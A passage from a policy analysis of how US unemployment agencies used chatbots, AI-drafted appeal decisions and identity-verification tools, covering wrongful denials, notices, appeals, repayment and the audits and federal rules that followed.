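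The warning protected the city more than the user, since anyone who can check each answer against the rules has little need for a chatbot. The city still expanded the chatbot in March 2025 to cover government services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that it still gave different answers to identical questions. When auditors asked about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", it gave them nothing useful, but when they wrote "5 year old kid", it gave a detailed reply. People who speak English as a second language are likely to get worse answers from such a tool.

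The city's technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy. Auditors recalculated the rate for August 2025 using every question asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%, noting that the office had left out answers it categorised as having "Room for Improvement". The office also put negative feedback at about 2.25% of responses, while the auditors put it at 71%. Both figures seem to come from the same 50 complaints, divided either by some 2,200 questions or by the 70 people who left a rating. The lower figure assumes that users who left no rating were satisfied, and the higher one covers only those who chose to leave one, who are probably unhappier than average. Grading a random sample of answers would have avoided the argument.

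Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026, and the city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. It had stayed online for 22 months after reporters showed that its answers could lead businesses to break the law.

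### Nevada's drafts of appeal decisions

Nevada's unemployment agency wants generative AI to draft appeal decisions. In August 2024, the state approved a contract with Google for a tool that reads the hearing transcript and documents, looks up the relevant law and earlier cases, and writes a proposed ruling. The referee who held the hearing then signs or revises it.

Nevada sought the tool because of a pandemic backlog of more than 40,000 appeals. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* cites the agency's director, Christopher Sewell, as saying that staff had already cut the backlog to under 5,000 by the time of the contract. A later opinion article gives more than 10,000 for that summer. By either figure, Nevada cleared most of the backlog without the tool.

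The agency promised to have a referee review every draft and to investigate every disagreement. A committee would check for bias and invented facts every week during development and every quarter afterwards. The contract also required at least 90% of the drafts to be correct, as judged by state workers. The IRS never set a measurable standard like this for its identity checks.

Public accounts of the tool's status conflict. In May 2025 the agency's technology chief, Carl Stanfield, said that work that once took a referee hours "now takes five minutes", according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that turnaround had fallen by up to 75%. But in March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned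 to start using it within weeks, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The earlier claims probably describe tests. The Nevada Independent's opinion article *Wrong answers, faster* treats the tool as already in use but gives no results from live appeals.

The agency deserves credit for the delay. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. Sewell said the agency had fixed both problems before launch. Under a pandemic deadline, those errors might well have reached claimants.

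The time savings depend on how carefully referees review. The tool needs about five minutes, and an agency spokesperson said that review adds 10 to 30. That saves a lot of time on an appeal that takes three hours by hand, but an appeal that takes 10 minutes by hand takes longer with the tool unless the referee skims. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings appear only if the review is very cursory.

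Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and referees catch four in five of those errors. Out of 10,000 appeals, 200 people would get a wrong decision, and a court generally can't reweigh the facts afterwards. Whether this is worse than the old process depends on how often referees err without drafts. The agency could estimate that by having a second referee decide a sample of old cases. It could also plant errors in some practice drafts and count how many of them referees catch. Since referees have already heard the case, they could record their own conclusion before opening the draft, which takes a minute and makes it much harder to simply go along with the draft.

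### Little harm or little measurement

There is much less evidence of harm from pandemic chatbots than from identity checks or fraud scores. Researchers measured how often identity products rejected genuine users, and California eventually confirmed that 600,000 of the claimants it had stopped were legitimate. The accounts of the Texas and Illinois chatbots contain no similar evidence.

This is partly because a stopped payment leaves a record and brings a complaint, while someone who misses a deadline because of a bad chatbot answer may never learn that it was bad. Agencies also treated chatbots as low-risk. The Washington Employment Security Department's *Employment Services Report* records that the state's technology office chose to oversee the department's new telephone system but not its virtual agent.

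The harm per conversation was probably small. A chatbot can't freeze a debit card, its users could often check the website too, and a short list of prepared answers limits errors. With 1% of calls getting through, even a mediocre chatbot probably helped more people than it misled. But small risks add up over millions of conversations, and both New York's reporters and Canada's auditors found serious errors as soon as they tested. The record of harm is thin mainly because little was measured, so it is weak evidence that chatbots did little harm.

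Newer deployments have only partly closed the gap. When Nebraska expanded an AI assistant from its motor vehicle department to the whole state in September 2026, officials cited 3,400 referrals to online services and a 20% drop in calls in some areas, according to StateScoop's *After successful DMV pilot, Nebraska expands Tyler Technologies AI tools statewide* (2026). A drop in calls is better evidence that a chatbot is helping than a rise in questions, though people also stop calling when they give up.

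An unemployment agency that keeps its chat logs could look for the harm directly. It could take 500 people who were recently denied benefits on procedural grounds after using the chatbot, and read what each had asked about the step they missed. At five minutes per transcript, this would take one employee about a week.

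## Notifying, hearing and repaying people wrongly denied

A claimant may lose benefits because their phone camera was too old or because a chatbot gave them the wrong deadline. The harm lasts until the agency fixes the mistake, so an agency that expects errors from its tools needs a quick way to correct those errors.

### What the agency owes a claimant

Before an agency refuses or stops a benefit, it should send the claimant a notice that gives the reason, with enough time and a working way to reply. A staff member should read the reply and decide. A claimant who still loses can appeal to a judge who had no part in the decision. If the claimant wins, the agency should pay them for every week they missed.

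Most of this has a basis in federal law. Under the Social Security Act, states get federal money to run UI only if their methods are reasonably calculated to pay benefits in full "when due" and anyone they deny can get a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also applies. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is entitled to depends on what they stand to lose, how often the existing procedure leads to wrong decisions, how much another safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. An agency can't weigh these factors if it has never measured its software's errors.

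None of these rules expressly requires a person to make the first decision. The reason to use a person is practical, because somebody has to read the claimant's explanation and have the authority to act on it. The tools agencies bought in 2020 could not read these explanations and had no authority to act on them.

The leading case on "when due" came from California. The state heard from both the worker and the employer, decided whether the worker was eligible, and started paying. But if the employer appealed, the state stopped the payments until it decided the appeal. In *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971), the Supreme Court held that stopping the payments violated the Social Security Act. The Court read "when due" as the earliest point when payment was administratively feasible after both sides had had a chance to be heard.

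*Java* protects people whom the state has already found eligible. It doesn't require a state to pay everyone who applies, so it gives less help to a new applicant stuck at an identity check. But under *Java*, it is hard for a state to defend stopping an existing claim for months while nobody looks at it.

### The 3.4 million procedural denials

Between the start of the pandemic and June 2021, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, under a broad rule that claims must comply with the department's regulations (section 1253(a) of the state's unemployment code). According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, in almost all of these cases the worker had not sent extra identity documents in time or EDD had not managed to process them.

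EDD's offices were full of unopened mail at the time, and fewer than 1% of callers reached staff. The department quadrupled its call-centre staff to more than 5,600 people, but the California State Auditor's *Report 2020-128/628.1* (2021) found that this barely raised the share of calls answered and that the new staff often couldn't help. Someone who had posted a birth certificate on time could therefore lose the claim because EDD hadn't opened the envelope, and would have almost no chance of finding out why.

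About 200,000 people appealed, roughly the number who appeal in a normal year over all types of dispute combined. The state's appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78% of these cases.

Only about 6% of the people denied had appealed, and they were not typical, so applying the 78% to all 3.4 million, which would give 2.7 million wrongful denials, is unreliable. Like the people who never answered EDD's request to verify their identity, those who didn't appeal probably included most of the thieves, but also many honest people who had missed the notice or found work. A successful appeal also shows only that EDD's reason was wrong, and the claimant might still have been ineligible for another reason.

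Assuming every successful appeal reversed a wrongful denial, EDD's error rate on the 3.4 million was about 5% if nobody else had a good case and about 99% if everyone who did not appeal had one. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that the state improperly denied about 1 million people during the pandemic. If all of those denials were procedural, the rate would be around 30%, which seems plausible but is only an estimate.

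A random sample would narrow the range considerably if it were drawn from all denials, not just those appealed. Staff could investigate 1,000 denials in the same way as a sample of flagged claims. For regular UI, they could start with the former employer, who knows whether the worker was laid off or is still at work (which would suggest a stolen identity). Suppose staff resolved 850 cases and found that 340 of those people were eligible. The share of all denied people who were eligible would then be between 34% and 49%, depending on the 150 unresolved cases, with about three points of sampling error at either end. At two hours a case, the investigation would take one employee about a year.

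The Legislative Analyst's Office recommended something close to this in August 2022. It proposed that the State Auditor and appeals judges review a random sample of people EDD had found ineligible, and separately examine the procedural rules that led to denials. In December 2025, the California State Auditor's *State High-Risk Audit Program* (2025) still described a closer examination of overturned denials as possible work for a future audit.

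### Why legislators saw only 705,000 denials

A 2020 law, AB 107, required EDD to send legislators weekly reports on the backlog and on how many workers it had found ineligible. By the last report, in June 2021, EDD had found 705,000 workers ineligible.

EDD had left out all the procedural denials. When the Legislative Analyst's Office asked about the gap, the department replied that it interpreted "found ineligible" as covering people who did not meet the state and federal eligibility rules, but not people who had failed to follow procedure. The two groups total about 4.1 million denials, so the reports covered roughly one in six.

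EDD's reading of the words is defensible, because a procedural denial involves no finding that the person was ineligible. But legislators wanted to know how many people were going without money, whatever the reason. They could have avoided the ambiguity by asking how many applicants EDD had not paid, broken down by reason, because "not paid" needs no interpretation.

EDD could also lose four out of five appeals over the same procedure without having to revisit it. A judge's ruling binds EDD only in that case, and only decisions by the full appeals board set precedent. EDD's practice was not to appeal when it lost, so the cases never reached the full board. The Legislative Analyst's Office wants the board to have the power to set policy. A simpler rule would be to suspend any ground for denial once claimants win more than half of the appeals against it. That would work slowly if appeals took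 months, so the agency would still need the random sample.

### Better notices

A 2021 law, AB 397, requires EDD to tell claimants how to correct an error before disqualifying them for it. Previously, a worker who misread a question on the certification form could receive a demand for repayment and lose future benefits without warning. The Legislative Analyst's Office calls the law an improvement but reports no results. The law deals with mistaken answers, so it would probably have done little for people whose documents were sitting in a mail sack.

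EDD also sent notices only by post, to the last address it had, according to *EDD Complaint* (2023), a lawsuit published by the law firm RBGG. People who lose their income often move, so they could miss a notice, and a finding of fraud added a 30% penalty to the debt. In a settlement, EDD agreed to send information about its decisions by email and text message and to rewrite its notices at an eighth-grade reading level, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Major Settlement to Improve EDD's Broken Notification System for Unemployment Benefits*. At least part of this remedy was available years earlier. EDD had begun texting claimants during the pandemic and could send up to a million messages a day, according to its *Recession Plan Response to California Senate Bill 390* (2022).

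There is little sign yet that EDD's first decisions have become much more accurate. In 2023 and 2024 the appeals board changed the decision in the claimant's favour on more than 43% of the issues claimants appealed. That figure covers appeals of every kind, so it can't be compared directly with the 78%. Appeals were also slow. As of March 2025 the board was resolving fewer than 4% of first-level appeals within 30 days, against a federal standard of 60%. Late in 2023, CalMatters reported that about 130,000 Californians were still fighting long appeals.

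### Paying people while the review continues

In July 2021, EDD began paying some claimants while it investigated them. Until then, it had stopped payment whenever it questioned a continuing claim. The law gave EDD two weeks to resolve such questions, but in late June about 120,000 people had been waiting more than 21 days, according to KTVU's *California EDD can't freeze unemployment checks, must 'pay now' during eligibility investigations*. The Center for Workers' Rights, an advocacy group, sued under the requirement to pay benefits "when due", and EDD agreed to change its practice but denied breaking the law.

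EDD's *Notice of Class Action Settlement* sets out the terms. If an eligibility question concerned only past weeks, EDD would keep paying. If it concerned current or future weeks, EDD had until the end of the week after it noticed the problem before it had to make a conditional payment, which the claimant would owe back if later found ineligible. EDD also had to explain the question and how to answer it. People did not qualify if they had an existing disqualification or an unpaid debt from an earlier overpayment, were fully employed, or were serving a penalty for a false statement.

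The conditional payment programme covered only people who had already received at least one payment. This excluded thieves who had not yet been paid, but also honest applicants who had received nothing. Many of the 3.4 million denials were over identity documents, which EDD usually requests near the start of a claim, so the programme would have missed many of those people.

EDD said it had paid hundreds of thousands of people under the programme who were still waiting for a decision, according to ABC10. It gave no total in dollars. If 200,000 people each received one week at about $600, including the $300 federal supplement, the total would be $120 million, and many surely received more. EDD's public account also omits how much of the money went to people it later found ineligible and how much it got back. A state law reproduced by Counsel Stack requires EDD to publish what it has billed,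 waived and recovered, but only for benefits paid between March 1, 2020 and January 12, 2021. That excludes conditional payments, which began six months later.

### Bills that arrived years later

In 2020, California had already paid people first and checked their eligibility later, with much less warning to claimants. To get money out, EDD put off many eligibility decisions, and for nine weeks that spring it paid people without making them certify. In January 2021, the State Auditor warned that up to 4.1 million claimants might have to repay some or all of their benefits, in some cases through no fault of their own, CBS News reported.

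The checking took until April 30, 2023. EDD had first expected to finish in July 2022 and then in September, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2020-128/628.1 Recommendation 11 Responses*. By then it was too late to collect much of the money, because state law barred EDD from issuing a repayment notice more than a year after the end of the claimant's benefit year unless it had found fraud or a deliberate false statement. In February 2023 EDD settled a claim over late notices, which freed about 600,000 people from repaying $711 million, or nearly $1,200 each, according to the Daily Journal's *600K won't have to repay state for wrongful EDD payments* (2023). EDD also agreed to refund people who had already paid.

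The other way to avoid repaying was to get a waiver. Congress let states forgive PUA overpayments in some circumstances, and EDD can waive a debt if the claimant was not at fault and repaying would cause financial hardship. But claimants have to apply with proof of income, which may exclude the same people who could not cope with the first form. A blanket waiver avoids this problem by forgiving the debts of a whole group at once. EDD applied to the Labor Department for blanket waivers, waited more than a year for an answer, and withdrew the applications once it had finished its reviews.

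Blanket waivers also forgive some people who knew they were not entitled to the money. A state can limit this drawback by excluding anyone who gave a false answer and by using the waiver only for payments it should have checked sooner.

Michigan made a different mistake by collecting debts before resolving the protests and appeals against them. Under a settlement announced in June 2024, workers could claim back what they had repaid in the meantime, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). An agency can avoid this mistake by waiting until the appeal is over, which does little more than delay collection.

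### Does paying first invite fraud?

An agency that pays claims while reviewing them will permanently lose some money to fraud. By May 2023, states had recovered only about 23% of the fraudulent overpayments they had identified. More criminals will also file fraudulent claims if they learn that suspicious ones get paid after two weeks.

But an agency can't fully make up for a late payment either. ABC7 News interviewed Oscar Alcaraz, who had verified his identity four times and certified for benefits 48 times. A year after EDD stopped his payments, they were still "pending", and he was homeless and sleeping on a friend's couch. Laurel Carter lost benefits in the mass suspension of December 2020 and, after six weeks of borrowing from family and friends, told LAist that ID.me had not responded. These two cases don't show how often delays led to homelessness, but they do show hardship that back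 pay doesn't cover. A court can add interest, and in the California Court of Appeal's *Brown v. Cal. Unemployment Ins. Appeals Bd* (2018) the claimant argued for 10% a year. Even at that rate, a $330 payment made four weeks late earns about $2.50.

We can roughly estimate the cost of paying people while their claims are under review. Suppose an agency pays each person $330 a week for four weeks and later recovers 23% of what it paid to those found ineligible. It loses about $1,000 on each ineligible person. For every eligible person paid on time, the agency therefore loses about $110 if 10% of the people under review are ineligible, and about $1,000 if half are.

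A payday lender typically charges about $15 per $100 for two weeks, so borrowing the same $1,320 for a month would cost a claimant about $400. At that cost, paying first is worth it if no more than about 28% of the people under review are ineligible. This threshold is crude because an eviction costs far more than $400, while some claimants have savings and would barely notice the delay. It also uses the recovery rate for fraud, and agencies probably recover more from people who made an honest mistake and still live and work in the state.

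The threshold suggests that the order of the checks matters a lot. When EDD accidentally paid claims with unresolved identity problems in 2020, about 45% of the claimants never proved who they were, well above the 28% threshold. The conditional payments of 2021 came months after EDD had introduced a stronger identity check. They went to people who had already been paid at least once, and the open questions were mostly about eligibility. The share of thieves was probably much lower, though this can't be confirmed without EDD's figures. An agency should therefore verify identity first, within days and in person if necessary, and then pay people while it resolves any other questions.

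Conditional payment also moves some of the risk onto claimants, who may spend the money on rent and then have to repay it. In California's programme, they could opt out only by no longer certifying for benefits. Sharing that risk according to who caused the delay would be fairer. If the agency has not decided a claim within, say, 60 days, it should bear the loss on any later payments unless it finds fraud.

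### What to have ready before launch

An agency can prepare a basic correction process while it is still buying the software, because none of the items below depends on the supplier.

| Part of the process | Minimum on the first day |
|---|---|
| Notice | Goes out before payment stops, by post, email and text, and names the missing item and the deadline |
| Reply | A bookable call, a place to hand in documents, and a deadline that pauses while the agency has unopened mail |
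| Decision | An employee checks the file and the incoming mail before any denial, and can overrule the software |
| Payment during review | The current week's benefit, once identity is settled, if there is no decision within two weeks |
| Appeal | Enough judges to meet the 30-day standard at the expected number of denials |
| Money | Back pay within days of a successful appeal, and no debt collection while an appeal is open |
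| Records | A weekly public count of everyone refused or stopped, by reason, and a random sample of denials for full review |

Pausing the deadline is the cheapest measure and would probably have helped the most people in California. It needs no extra staff, only a rule against disqualifying anyone for a missing document until EDD has opened all mail that arrived before the deadline.

Having an employee look at every denial is manageable, even in an emergency. California's 3.4 million procedural denials work out at about 50,000 a week. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 420 people working 30 hours a week, compared with the 5,600 in EDD's call centres. Fifteen minutes is enough only if staff can search for a document on a screen, so the agency has to scan its mail first. If it has too few reviewers to check every denial, it should stop fewer claims.

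The agency should also rehearse before launch, for example by having 50 employees from other departments play claimants whom the software has wrongly rejected, with only the notice to guide them. If most of them can't get their test claims restored within two weeks, the agency isn't ready to stop real claims.

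## Testing whether oversight caught up

An agency that launched its tools without safeguards could still have added them after the emergency. The easiest sign to find is a rule requiring a safeguard, but the rule protects people only if the agency follows it, someone measures how often the system makes mistakes about people, and bad results lead to changes in the system. For example, a state might open a counter where people can prove their identity because a rule requires one. The state can tell whether one counter is enough only if someone counts how many people the online check turns away, and that count helps only if it affects the budget.

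### The 2023 warning about face matching

The temporary federal unemployment programmes ended on September 6, 2021. Almost 19 months later, the Labor Department's inspector general sent the department an urgent alert about face matching, which states had been using since 2020. The alert, Department of Labor OIG's *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification* (2023), drew on a survey of 46 state agencies that reportedly used contractors to check identities. Of the 44 that replied, 24 had contractors that used face matching, 13 had contractors that used other checks, and seven said they had no identity-checking contractor. The auditors then checked the 24 agencies' face-matching contracts for basic terms.

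| Missing from the contract | States, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Which kind of face matching the contractor would use | 18 |
| Requirements for storing the data | 15 |
| A requirement to destroy the data | 13 |
| The identity standard for face matching | 10 |
| A method for checking compliance | 6 |

Contractors may have protected the data anyway, and some states may not have given the auditors every document. But people can't change their faces after a data breach the way they can change a password, so a state should require in writing that contractors destroy the data.

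The auditors also asked the department what states had done to test for bias. It knew of no specific tests, although Oregon had already studied completion rates by group and shared the results with other states.

The Department of Labor's inspector general recommended that the department issue guidance on alternatives to face matching and on contract terms for biometric data, and that it require states to test for bias and report the results. The department agreed to all three recommendations and promised guidance by the end of September 2023.

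The Department of Labor beat that deadline. On April 27 it published *Additional American Rescue Plan Act ARPA Funding and Support for States* (2023), a letter requiring every state that used identity proofing to provide a non-digital option. The department cancelled the letter 77 days later, after Congress took back half of the $2 billion fund behind the grants it offered. The department's replacement, *Announcement of Grant Opportunities and National Identity ID Verification Offering* (2023), kept the requirement and added that the option must not take substantially more time or effort than the online check. It also required states that use face matching to "test the system for biases" and work with their suppliers to fix any problems.

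That passage does not specify a method, pass mark or date, or require anyone to report the results. The department recommended contract terms but did not require them.

It also recommended that states collect data on identity checks, including how many people fail online and then prove their identity another way. That number would have been the most useful one to make compulsory. If 10,000 people start an online check, 1,500 fail and 600 of those later pass in person, the online check wrongly rejected about 6% of those who started. The true rate would probably be higher, because some honest people give up after failing, but even a minimum estimate from every state would have been a large improvement.

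Elsewhere in the letter, the department advised states to issue an immediate denial when someone who has already been paid misses the deadline to prove their identity, though it also asked them to be careful about which warning signs justify stopping payment at once. But California's experience had shown that denials for missed deadlines can affect many honest people when an agency isn't opening its mail.

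The Department of Labor OIG's entry in the public record now lists all three of its recommendations as closed, but gives no closing date or test results. Auditors probably closed them because the department had issued the guidance it promised. The alert therefore produced a rule on bias testing, but the nearest equivalent to a published test is Oregon's study of completion rates, which came before the alert.

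### The March 2026 letter

In 2023 the department had also agreed to pay the transaction costs of states that used the government-run identity checks, through Login.gov or at post offices. By March 2026, 22 states were using the offer and another 25 had signed agreements to share data. The Department of Labor raised the online Login.gov check to IAL2, which added a selfie (*Announcement of Enhancements to Identity Verification Services and Funding Opportunity*, 2026).

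The post office check changed too. It used to be a separate service, and the department had told states that it satisfied the requirement for a non-digital option. In the new version, applicants must create a Login.gov account with an email address and have some of their details checked online before they receive the barcode to take to the counter. The department acknowledged that this is no longer a non-digital option and told states to provide another.

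That classification was right, but a state whose only non-digital option was the post office will now break the rule when it moves to the new version unless it finds a replacement. The department gives states 12 months, or another agreed period, to correct such problems. Before a state joins, the department also assesses whether the state's identity checks give people due process, but it bases this assessment on the state's own answers to a questionnaire.

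The letter also confirmed the end of a plan to measure results. Neither Login.gov nor the Postal Service collected the data needed to compare groups, so in 2023 the department decided to require participating states to provide records on individual claimants. In April 2025 it told states by email that they no longer had to provide the records. The letter gives no reason, but it was probably that the department had wanted the records partly to study equity, and the new administration had ordered an end to federal equity programmes that January. Sending so many personal records to Washington also raised a reasonable privacy objection, which the department could have met by asking each state for totals.

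### Privacy checks without performance goals at the IRS

The IRS was much stricter about privacy than about whether people could get through its identity check. After the protests of early 2022, it wrote 12 privacy directives into its orders for ID.me's service. Besides deleting biometric data, ID.me had to delete recordings of remote chat sessions within 30 days and give the IRS proof of the deletions.

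GAO found that the IRS had followed up by inspecting an ID.me site in Virginia, reviewing the code that deletes data, and comparing the company's usage figures with IRS access logs. ID.me passed the reviews of its deletion code.

The IRS did nothing comparable for performance. It had no measurable goals, and officials could not show that they had routinely evaluated the service or that ID.me's reports reached the right people. Officials had a dashboard showing how many people gave up while uploading a document, failed the document check or abandoned the selfie, and how long the process took. But without goals, they had no agreed way to tell whether these figures were bad.

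ID.me did act on some of its own data. Company officials told GAO that they had added help for people in Puerto Rico, and for people in the Mississippi Delta without adequate broadband. These changes may well have been useful, but the supplier was deciding which problems mattered and whether it had solved them.

Privacy probably got more attention because members of Congress had complained about it publicly, and because an inspector can find out fairly quickly whether a company deletes a file, while it is much harder to find out whether someone was wrongly rejected.

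GAO also found that ID.me's AI was missing from the IRS's inventory of AI uses. Federal rules require most agencies to keep such an inventory and to include AI they buy. ID.me described its use of AI on its website, but an IRS official who worked with the company did not know that the agency's AI rules should apply.

The IRS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. It added two ID.me entries to its internal inventory in September 2025, and GAO closed that recommendation. By June 2026 the IRS had named an accountable official and made a preliminary decision on whether the uses were high-impact, the category with the strictest safeguards. GAO still lists the other three as open. In May 2026 the IRS had draft goals, which it planned to adopt by July. It planned to set minimum performance levels, and a procedure for suppliers that miss them, by October.

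These plans are sensible but late. According to GAO, officials had called the expiry of Treasury's ID.me agreement in August 2025 a chance to improve oversight. But Treasury signed the new five-year agreement that December, before the IRS had adopted any goals.

### How long each step took

The table counts months from the start of use, shown in brackets. For the states, the start is August 2020, the date of Arizona's contract with ID.me. For the IRS it is June 2021.

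| Safeguard | Warning | Rule | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| States: non-digital option | March 2023 (31) | April 2023 (32) | No national count by December 2026 (76) |
| States: bias tests | March 2023 (31) | July 2023 (35) | None in the public record by December 2026 (76) |
| States: contract terms on destroying data | March 2023 (31) | Advice only, July 2023 (35) | None in the public record by December 2026 (76) |
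| IRS: privacy directives | January 2022 (7) | February 2022 (8) | June 2025 at the latest (48) |
| IRS: entry in the AI inventory | June 2025 (48) | December 2020, before use began | September 2025 (51) |
| IRS: performance goals | June 2025 (48) | September 2014, before use began | Draft only, May 2026 (59) |

Some of the dates are debatable. The warning about IRS privacy came from an outside advisory council and members of Congress, not an auditor. The IRS added video checks without a selfie in February 2022, but GAO doesn't date the other directives. NIST had also reported differences between demographic groups in December 2019, before the states' contracts began. If that report counts as the warning about bias, the rule came 43 months after the warning instead of four.

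The dates in the table show that, for the states' safeguards, most of the time before the rule had passed before the inspector general issued a warning. The department responded within four months of that warning. Two of the IRS's obligations were older than its contract with ID.me, and it met neither until auditors asked. Writing rules faster would therefore have achieved little. An auditor who read the states' contracts for a few weeks in 2021 could have found the same missing terms about two years earlier.

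Since 2015, the department had also told states that federal law requires access to unemployment benefits, and it added to that guidance in May 2020. But an auditor can check little against such a general duty unless someone turns it into a number or a deadline.

### White House rules on federal AI

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) goes further than the Labor Department's guidance by requiring federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it. The safeguards include tests before launch, monitoring for harm, fail-safes and a consistent way to appeal, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The deadline was April 3, 2026. The previous administration's version had set a deadline of December 1, 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal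 continuity in federal AI policy*.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the new deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed compliance records for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. This is some evidence that the rule can change which systems an agency runs. Several departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had posted no update.

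Agencies also decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, and changing the label removes the obligations. The Energy Department relabelled two general office assistants at one laboratory, which seems reasonable if they only help staff with documents. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and in September 2026 its inspector general told it to classify its AI uses better (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

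People claiming unemployment benefits get little from these rules because OMB's memo doesn't cover state agencies. The Labor Department lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. GSA, which runs Login.gov, did not rank its uses by risk in the inventory that FedScoop examined. So a claimant may have to pass a government-run face match that neither agency labels as high-impact in its inventory.

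Agencies covered by the rules still need enough people to carry them out. In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If other agencies are in the same position, they could promise human review in their records without having anyone to do it.

### More fraud caught, but no count of mistakes

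Evermore and Parker surveyed 34 state agencies for their August 2026 brief. Most of the agencies said that only a small part of their overpayments goes to criminals, another encouraging sign besides the shift to flagging fraud before payment. Attempts continued, and every agency had seen at least two types of fraud in the past year, most often fake identities and invented employers. The newer checks are probably keeping out many thieves.

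The brief mentions the need to balance detection against false positives, but it gives no rate of wrongful rejection. The share of suspected fraud flagged before payment can't replace that rate, because it can improve when an agency makes more mistakes. Suppose a state suspects fraud in 1,000 claims and flags 800 of them before paying, or 80%. If it also wrongly flags 1,000 honest claims before paying them, the share rises to 90% (1,800 of 2,000).

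The federal government has not collected the missing figures either. In April 2021 the Labor Department sent states its inspector general's lists of suspicious claimants, with instructions for investigating them. The inspector general reported in June 2026 that the department had neither monitored the investigations nor required states to report the results. Department officials had considered their oversight responsibilities limited.

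They had a point, since states decide individual claims. But between January 2021 and July 2022 the department made $562.6 million available to states for preventing fraud and recovering overpayments, and it could have asked for results in return. As a condition of its 2023 grants, it required states to share confidential claims data with the inspector general for audits and fraud investigations, which was a much bigger request than a count of flagged people who turned out to be honest.

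The department gave $219 million to 45 states and the District of Columbia to make benefits easier to claim. Department of Labor OIG's *ETA Did Not Ensure ARPA Grants Demonstrated Improvements in Access* found that the department also failed to make sure states could show that the money had improved access. Some of the projects may have worked even so.

The Department of Labor OIG's *Audit of Unemployment Insurance Information Technology Modernization* (2026), which began in April 2026, examines whether states used federal grants to improve their computer systems and how prepared they are for another emergency. The first document request concerned Kentucky, New Jersey and West Virginia. Auditors could learn a lot by asking each state to simulate a week with ten times the usual claims, including the paper mail and video calls.

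Readiness also depends on reliable funding. According to Wisconsin DWD (2026), the state's workforce department, the Labor Department ended $29 million of the state's modernisation grants without notice in May 2025. A state that loses funding partway through a project may have to run its old and new systems side by side for longer than planned.

### An exemption with no end date

Emergency rules can outlast an emergency without anyone deciding to extend them. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency normally needs OMB approval to collect the same information from many people or organisations, and the public must have a chance to comment on the questions. In March 2020, Congress exempted the unemployment provisions of the CARES Act from these requirements. This was reasonable, because states needed reporting instructions within days and the review usually takes months.

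Congress attached the exemption to a part of the law and gave it no end date. In March 2021 it added the $2 billion fund for fraud prevention, access and timely payment to the same part, so the exemption covered the fund too. In its March 2026 letter, the Department of Labor cited the exemption for a quarterly progress report that states must file if they accept grants for the new identity checks. Those grants run until the end of 2028, more than seven years after the emergency programmes ended.

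The same letter requires a routine financial report, whose OMB approval expires in July 2028. That form will therefore come up for review before the grants end, but the form created under the emergency exemption won't.

This case probably does little direct harm. States, not claimants, fill in the form, and grants of up to $400,000 hardly justify months of review. But states report their progress on the form as a narrative, and public comment would have let claimants' advocates request a count of people who fail the check and later prove who they are. Oversight can miss useful information in this way even when no one abuses the exemption.

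Safeguards can expire before exemptions do. In December 2025 the White House told agencies to obtain documents from AI suppliers that include test scores for accuracy and bias. That guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Congress could similarly make each emergency exemption expire six months after the programme it was written for ends, and require a separate vote before the exemption covers new money. Agencies could still act as quickly as they need to in the first weeks, and anyone who wanted to keep the exemption would have to explain why.

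## Judging how much of the harm the emergency caused

Agencies added safeguards late, but that doesn't show that the rush of 2020 caused the harm. An agency that takes three years to open a counter for identity checks might have neglected it without an emergency too. If haste was the problem, agencies can write contracts and notices in advance. But if an agency was already inclined to refuse people, more time to prepare may only help it refuse them more efficiently.

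| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Emergency speed removed safeguards | Wrongful denials are rare before the emergency and in systems built without one |
| Agencies already favoured denial | Wrongful denials are common in ordinary years, including those that staff decide |
| Old technology and low funding failed under load | Delays grow with the number of claims, and agencies with newer systems do much better |
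| Automation itself was at fault | Errors rise when software takes over a decision, even in calm years |

More than one of these can be true at once.

### California before 2020

Judges overturned about half of the denials that Californian workers appealed between 2014 and 2021, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. The economy was strong for most of those years. In a typical year, 5% to 10% of all applicants were denied and then won on appeal. The office's best guess is that improper denials cost eligible workers $500 million to $1 billion a year. The error rate among all denials could be well below half, but EDD was wrongly refusing many people long before the pandemic.

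Some of these mistakes had nothing to do with fraud software. EDD denied one claim because forecasters expected employment in the worker's occupation to shrink by 0.9% across the state, although the legal test is only whether a job market exists. The Legislative Analyst's Office traces the pattern to incentives. Employers pay higher taxes when their former workers claim benefits. EDD gives employers a 100-page guide to managing those costs and an "Employer Bill of Rights", but has no equivalent document for workers.

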